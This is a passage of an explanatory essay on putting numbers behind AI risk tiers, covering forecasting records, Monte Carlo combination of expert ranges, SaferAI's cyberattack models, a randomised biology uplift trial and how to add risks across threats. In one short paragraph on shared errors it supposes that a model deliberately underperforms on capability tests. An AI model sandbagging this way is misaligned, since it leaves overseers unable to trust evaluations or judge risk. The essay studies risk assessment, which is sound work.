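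The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The specialists were less wrong about AI progress, giving the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension among those on which both groups' forecasts were too low.

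These forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but that doesn't show that estimates of catastrophe are also too low, because harm depends on attackers and defences too. In the earlier example, a novice-friendly model raised the five-year chance of a biological attack from 1% to 8%. An assessor who gave such a model a 10% chance of appearing would put the overall likelihood of an attack at 1.7%. Raising that 10% to 50% would bring the overall likelihood to 4.5%. The record on AI progress is a reason to raise the chance that such a model appears, but it doesn't show whether the 1% and 8% are too high or too low.

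Repeated surveys may eventually provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports new answers to a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that the panel first answered in summer 2025. Changes over a year will reflect both inconsistency and sensible responses to news, so comparing the answers tests how opinion moves rather than whether the answers are repeatable. The panel has also shown that survey results are easy to misread. According to a comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader noticed that one question was framed as a prediction about other people's judgements, and the Institute revised its report.

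The Delphi panel's forecasts can be checked in September 2030, but even then they will be hard to score. If none of the 24 catastrophes has happened, the panel may look far too pessimistic. With 18 independent risks at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of no catastrophe would have been only 11%. But if the risks overlapped completely, only the most likely one, at 21.5%, would matter. The chance of no catastrophe would then have been 78.5%, and the panel would have expected that outcome. People will also disagree about what happened, because the survey didn't specify how to decide whether AI caused a $100 billion loss or the breakdown of a society.

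An assessor can make a new set of ratings easier to check by adding short-term forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. Raters might estimate the chance that a confirmed AI-assisted attack will shut down a water plant within a year, or that a public model will pass a specified test of laboratory skills. If they give a 10% chance to each of a hundred separate events, about ten should happen, give or take three. If thirty happen, the estimates are too low and the assessor has reason to raise them. If ten happen, readers have some reason to trust the raters on similar questions, but still no direct evidence about an event that might happen once in a thousand years.

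## Putting numbers behind the tiers

Nobody can build a track record on events that happen once in a thousand years, so an assessor who wants a number for one has to work it out from parts that are easier to judge. In quantified risk modelling, the assessor splits a scenario into a few inputs, asks experts for a range for each, combines the ranges by computer, and only then assigns a tier.

Aviation regulators already use numbers of this kind as limits. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to once in 114,155 aircraft years. AI developers mostly define their limits by what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative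 ones tied to risk.

### From four inputs to a tier

Take an invented scenario in which a group makes a toxic agent and releases it in a crowded place. The assessor needs four inputs, first without AI and then with it:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | 90% range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that might try | 200 | 200 | 63–630 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.025–0.25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | 0.6–6.3% |
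| Deaths per successful attack | 400 | 400 | 130–1,300 |

Multiplying the first three gives the expected number of successful attacks a year, which is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1 without AI and 200 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.32 with it. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five years is

1 − e^(−5 × 0.1) ≈ 39% without AI

1 − e^(−5 × 0.32) ≈ 80% with AI

AI more than triples the rate but only doubles the probability, because a probability can't exceed 100%. An assessor who reports only the probability therefore understates the change.

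The last column gives the range in which the experts are 90% sure the true value lies. Each range is tenfold from bottom to top. Suppose that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and three tenfold ranges multiply to a range of

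10^√3 ≈ 54-fold

The rate with AI could then be anywhere from 0.04 to 2.4 attacks a year, and the probability of at least one attack in five years anywhere from 20% to almost 100%. Multiplying by deaths per attack adds a fourth tenfold range, which widens the total range to 10^√4, or 100-fold. The central estimate is 0.32 attacks a year × 400 deaths per attack = 128 deaths a year, with a range from 13 to 1,280.

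A Monte Carlo simulation can also combine the ranges. The computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the four values, records the answer and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 120 groups, 0.11 attempts, 3% success and 250 deaths, which comes to 99 deaths a year. Another might be 400 groups, 0.1 attempts, 4% success and 700 deaths, or 1,120 a year. A formula gives the answer for lognormal ranges, but ranges of other shapes usually need a simulation.

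Now suppose that the assessment calls a threat critical above 1,000 expected deaths a year, high from 100 to 1,000, and medium below 100. The draws fall into the tiers like this:

| | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| With AI | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Reporting the second row is more honest than reporting only "high", which has an even chance of being wrong. The row also shows that AI has made the critical tier several times as likely, which "high" leaves out.

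When a decision still needs a single tier, the assessor should use the mean of the draws, because that is the expected harm. A few draws with thousands of deaths raise the mean to 341 deaths a year, well above the central estimate of 128. Without AI, the mean is about 107, which falls in the high tier even though three-quarters of the draws fall in the medium tier.

Multiplying best guesses gives a much lower estimate. Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which for a lognormal range is lower than the median. The four most likely values here multiply to only 18 deaths a year, so the threat would be rated medium, even though the same beliefs give a mean of 341.

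The 54-fold and 100-fold ranges also depend on the inputs being independent. They probably aren't, since more groups will try an attack that has become easier. If the first three inputs rose and fell together, none of their errors would cancel out, and the range for the rate would widen to a thousandfold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet account for the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

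### Asking experts for ranges

For most AI threats, experts have to estimate the ranges. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method in which experts discuss their first estimates as a group before revising them in private. An analyst then combines the revised estimates.

Each expert gives four answers for every input: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The stated confidence matters because people mean different things by "plausible". If an expert gives a tenfold range but is only 70% confident in it, the equivalent 90% range for a lognormal quantity is about 39-fold. An analyst who treated the tenfold range as a 90% range would greatly overstate the expert's certainty.

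The questions also have to specify how capable the AI is. Murray and colleagues show the experts a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and ask them to assume that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. After they have done this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, an analyst can use a new model's benchmark score to estimate its risk without consulting the experts again.

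In each draw, the simulation takes all its inputs from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks there are 1,000 groups, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and another thinks there are 10 groups, each with a 10% chance. If every group tries once, both experts expect one successful attack. Mixing their inputs could instead give 100 expected successes (1,000 groups at 10%) or 0.01 (10 groups at 0.1%), and neither expert believes either figure.

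### SaferAI's models of cyberattack

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored developers' safety frameworks, has applied this method most fully to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates yearly losses in dollars without AI, with the best AI systems of October 2025, and with a future system able to solve essentially every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

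Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine accepted, and they rated only one of the study's nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. That scenario had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers told an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of security expert.

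The AI systems of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. No single input drove the increase across all the scenarios. The more capable future system raised expected losses further. The researchers describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, for two reasons. The AI estimators predicted that current tools would hinder a skilled attacker. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI, and narrowing a skewed range lowers its mean. In the toxic agent example, keeping every central estimate but shrinking each range from tenfold to threefold would cut the mean from 341 deaths a year to 160. An assessor who saw that drop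 in a report might wrongly credit it to better defences.

Both the humans and the AI model rated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, three quantities that were each 70% lower would make the product about 37 times smaller. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI's. We can't tell from this whose estimates were closer to the truth, but the other eight results would probably have been higher with human raters.

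The human answers also had faults. One expert estimated an input with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. People whose answers were far from the group's didn't reliably give wider ranges, though they might have if they had taken their colleagues' views as evidence.

Some of the models' assumptions push the estimates up and others push them down, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve, which raises the estimates. The main one that lowers them is the focus on average damage per attack, which makes it easy to miss a rare attack that costs a hundred times the average.

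One of the models makes a prediction that outsiders could check. When AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang that both steals and encrypts data should carry out substantially more attacks, enough for companies that track these gangs to notice. If AI reaches that level and the gangs don't attack more often, the model needs revising. An increase would be harder to explain, because AI ability and criminal methods are both changing.

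*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) uses the method to look for safety thresholds that different developers could share. It adds a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. The multiplier is 1 for public access over the internet, lower for access limited to trusted customers, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download and modify.

The inputs for cyberattacks are the researchers' own estimates, offered as an illustration. Even the baseline is uncertain. The researchers put worldwide cyber damage without AI at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A 1% increase due to AI would be $5 billion on the first figure and $166 million on the second. For biological weapons, the researchers decided the evidence was too thin to support any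 number and used the model to identify what was missing.

### Rough bands and simulated scores

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks for less precise estimates. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance that a sequence of failures will damage a reactor core. In the AI version, assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, then trace the paths from each to harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

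Broad bands suit AI because its parts don't have known failure rates, unlike a power grid's transformers and breakers, whose records an engineer can combine. A language model may also fail in a way its designers never considered.

According to Murray and colleagues, the framework suggests estimating likelihood as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor puts these three probabilities at 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.001%, and multiplying the highest gives 1%. The top of this range is 1,000 times the bottom, compared with 54 times in the simulation, because this method allows all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. The wider range is safer to publish when the assessor doesn't know whether the errors are related. Unlike the earlier formula for P(harm), this calculation leaves out attacks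 that would have succeeded without the new capability.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores the risk of AI systems failing in places such as hospitals and banks. The researchers sorted these failures into 29 groups using more than 1,200 recorded incidents. CORTEX multiplies likelihood by impact, gives extra weight to severe outcomes, and adjusts the result for factors such as regulation and where the system is running. Finally, it uses Monte Carlo simulation to show how much the score might vary.

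Whether that layer adds information depends on the inputs. If they are frequencies and sums of money, the simulation produces a distribution of losses. If they are ratings from 1 to 5, it inherits the faults of ordinal arithmetic. Suppose threat R scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Threat S scores 3 for likelihood, and its impact is equally likely to be 2 or 5:

| Numbers given to the five levels | R | S, on average |
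|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 | 3,125 | 7,875 |

R is the worse threat under the first set of numbers, and S is worse under the second. Both sets put the levels in the same order, so ordinal ratings give no reason to prefer either set. A million simulated draws would estimate S's average very precisely at 10.5, but that wouldn't help anyone choose between the threats. Simulation can still show how much a score depends on one doubtful rating, which is useful when a single level separates two tiers.

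The incident records could help replace the ratings with real frequencies, but not on their own. They can show that people report one kind of failure twice as often as another. To calculate a likelihood, an assessor also needs the number of systems in use, including those that never failed.

### What a laboratory trial could and couldn't measure

An experiment can replace a guess about one input. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions.

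Half the participants could use the internet. The other half could also use leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| Group | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 4 of 77 | 5.2% |

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

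The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. The AI group did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. The AI models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

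To see what this uncertainty does to a forecast, suppose that the trial's ratio applied to the 1% success rate in the toxic agent example and that AI changed nothing else:

| Effect of AI on success | Chance of an attack in five years |
|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 31% |
| No effect | 39% |
| 1.42 times | 51% |
| 2.62 times | 73% |

After eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people, the forecast could still fall by 8 points or rise by 34. The true uncertainty is greater, because succeeding at a laboratory task is not the same as carrying out an attack. Even a perfect trial would fix only the success rate, one of the four inputs, which would narrow the range for deaths from hundredfold to 54-fold.

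The trial also provides a check on multiplying the gains from each step. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of the three core tasks, an assessor might expect it to make completing all three about 2.9 times as likely (1.42³). Hong and colleagues' estimate for the whole sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.42 figure is for a hypothetical typical task, and AI may have helped less with some of the real ones. Skill probably matters too, because people who get through the first task would tend to manage the next one without help. An assessor who tests the whole sequence doesn't have to guess at these effects.

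Newer AI models may help beginners more than those of mid-2025 did. Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks because, they point out, trials of this kind are expensive and soon out of date. But a benchmark score doesn't show how much a beginner could actually do with the model's help, which is what the trial was designed to measure.

### Adding up across threats

A minister may want the chance that any of the threats on a list will happen, which depends on how the threats are related. Suppose there are 24, as in the Delphi survey, and each has a 5% chance over five years:

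| How the threats are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| They all happen or none does | 5% |
| They share a cause | 45% |
| They are independent | 71% |

The last figure, 71%, is 1 − 0.95²⁴. The middle figure assumes a 10% chance of bad conditions, such as dangerous AI models spreading before anyone has working safeguards. Each threat has a 32% chance under those conditions and a 2% chance otherwise, which still averages 5%. If some threats made others less likely, the chance of at least one could be above 71%.

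The expected number of catastrophes is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 in every row. Analysts can therefore add up expected harm without knowing how the threats are related, as long as no two threats count the same deaths and one disaster doesn't make another deadlier. The relationship still matters to emergency planners, because the chance of five or more catastrophes is under 1% if the threats are independent, but there is a 5% chance of facing all 24 at once if they always happen together.

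Estimates can also share an error even when the threats are unrelated. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, perhaps because the model is deliberately underperforming. Every estimate based on those tests will then be too low. If there is a 20% chance that this has happened and the true risk is ten times the estimate, the expected risk from each threat is 0.8 + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8 times the published figure. Averaging across more threats doesn't remove this error.

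SaferAI doesn't give a total for cyber risk because its nine models leave out much of cybercrime. The researchers had to define each scenario narrowly to make it specific enough to estimate, so adding up the estimates would give a total only for the attacks they chose to model.

### Objections, and when to publish only a tier

The most common complaint about such numbers is false precision. A figure of 39% looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it but forget the range. Rounding the figure and printing the range first both help. Replacing the number with a word doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and it makes disagreements harder to trace. If one assessor calculates 0.32 attacks a year as 200 × 0.08 × 0.02 and another gets 0.016 from 200 × 0.08 × 0.001, they can see at once that they disagree only about the success rate. If they had written only "high" and "medium", they might need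 a long discussion to discover this.

In a LessWrong post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI compares the first AI risk models to WASH-1400, a 1970s study of nuclear reactor accidents, and expects early estimates to be similarly imperfect. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since reactor engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail.

A more serious objection is that, with so few records, the inputs are invented. Simulation can't create evidence, and if all four inputs are guesses, the result is a guess too. Simulation does at least make the guesses consistent with one another and show which of them affect the tier. An assessor should say which inputs come from measurement, which from past cases and which from opinion.

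Reviewers can catch some bad inputs. SaferAI secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of its reviewers, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But the test involved only one expert, in cybersecurity, where estimates can be compared with past attacks. A reviewer of a loss-of-control model would have much less evidence to check estimates against.

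Models also omit pathways, which makes their totals too low. Risk modellers often include a term for pathways they haven't listed, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspects that experts would give better answers if someone described the AI model to them and asked for the yearly risk. Murray and colleagues partly agree, because an expert's overall judgement may allow for pathways that a detailed breakdown leaves out. But an expert who gives only an overall figure may also have forgotten a step, and nobody else can check whether they did.

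Asking experts for both a step-by-step breakdown and a direct estimate is sensible. If the breakdown gives 0.32 attacks a year and the same experts say 0.03 when asked directly, they have either set the number for some step too high or overlooked something in their direct estimate. Finding out which is more useful than averaging the two. Too few cases of serious harm from AI have been recorded to show which method is more accurate.

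Sometimes it is better to report a tier without numbers. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for slow, spreading harms such as disruption to the labour market, which may not involve separate attempts that can be counted. Numbers are also a poor use of experts' time when they wouldn't change the decision. If a water company can disconnect its control systems from the internet for a few thousand pounds, it doesn't need a month of expert work to find out whether the threat is high or critical.

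Numbers are least useful when the ranges are so wide that the simulation gives each of the three tiers about a third of the draws. Three equal percentages in a table mean only that the assessor doesn't know which tier is right, though readers may mistake them for a finding. A severe threat in this position could go in a high tier as a precaution, with a sentence explaining that the tier reflects its severity and that nobody could estimate its likelihood.
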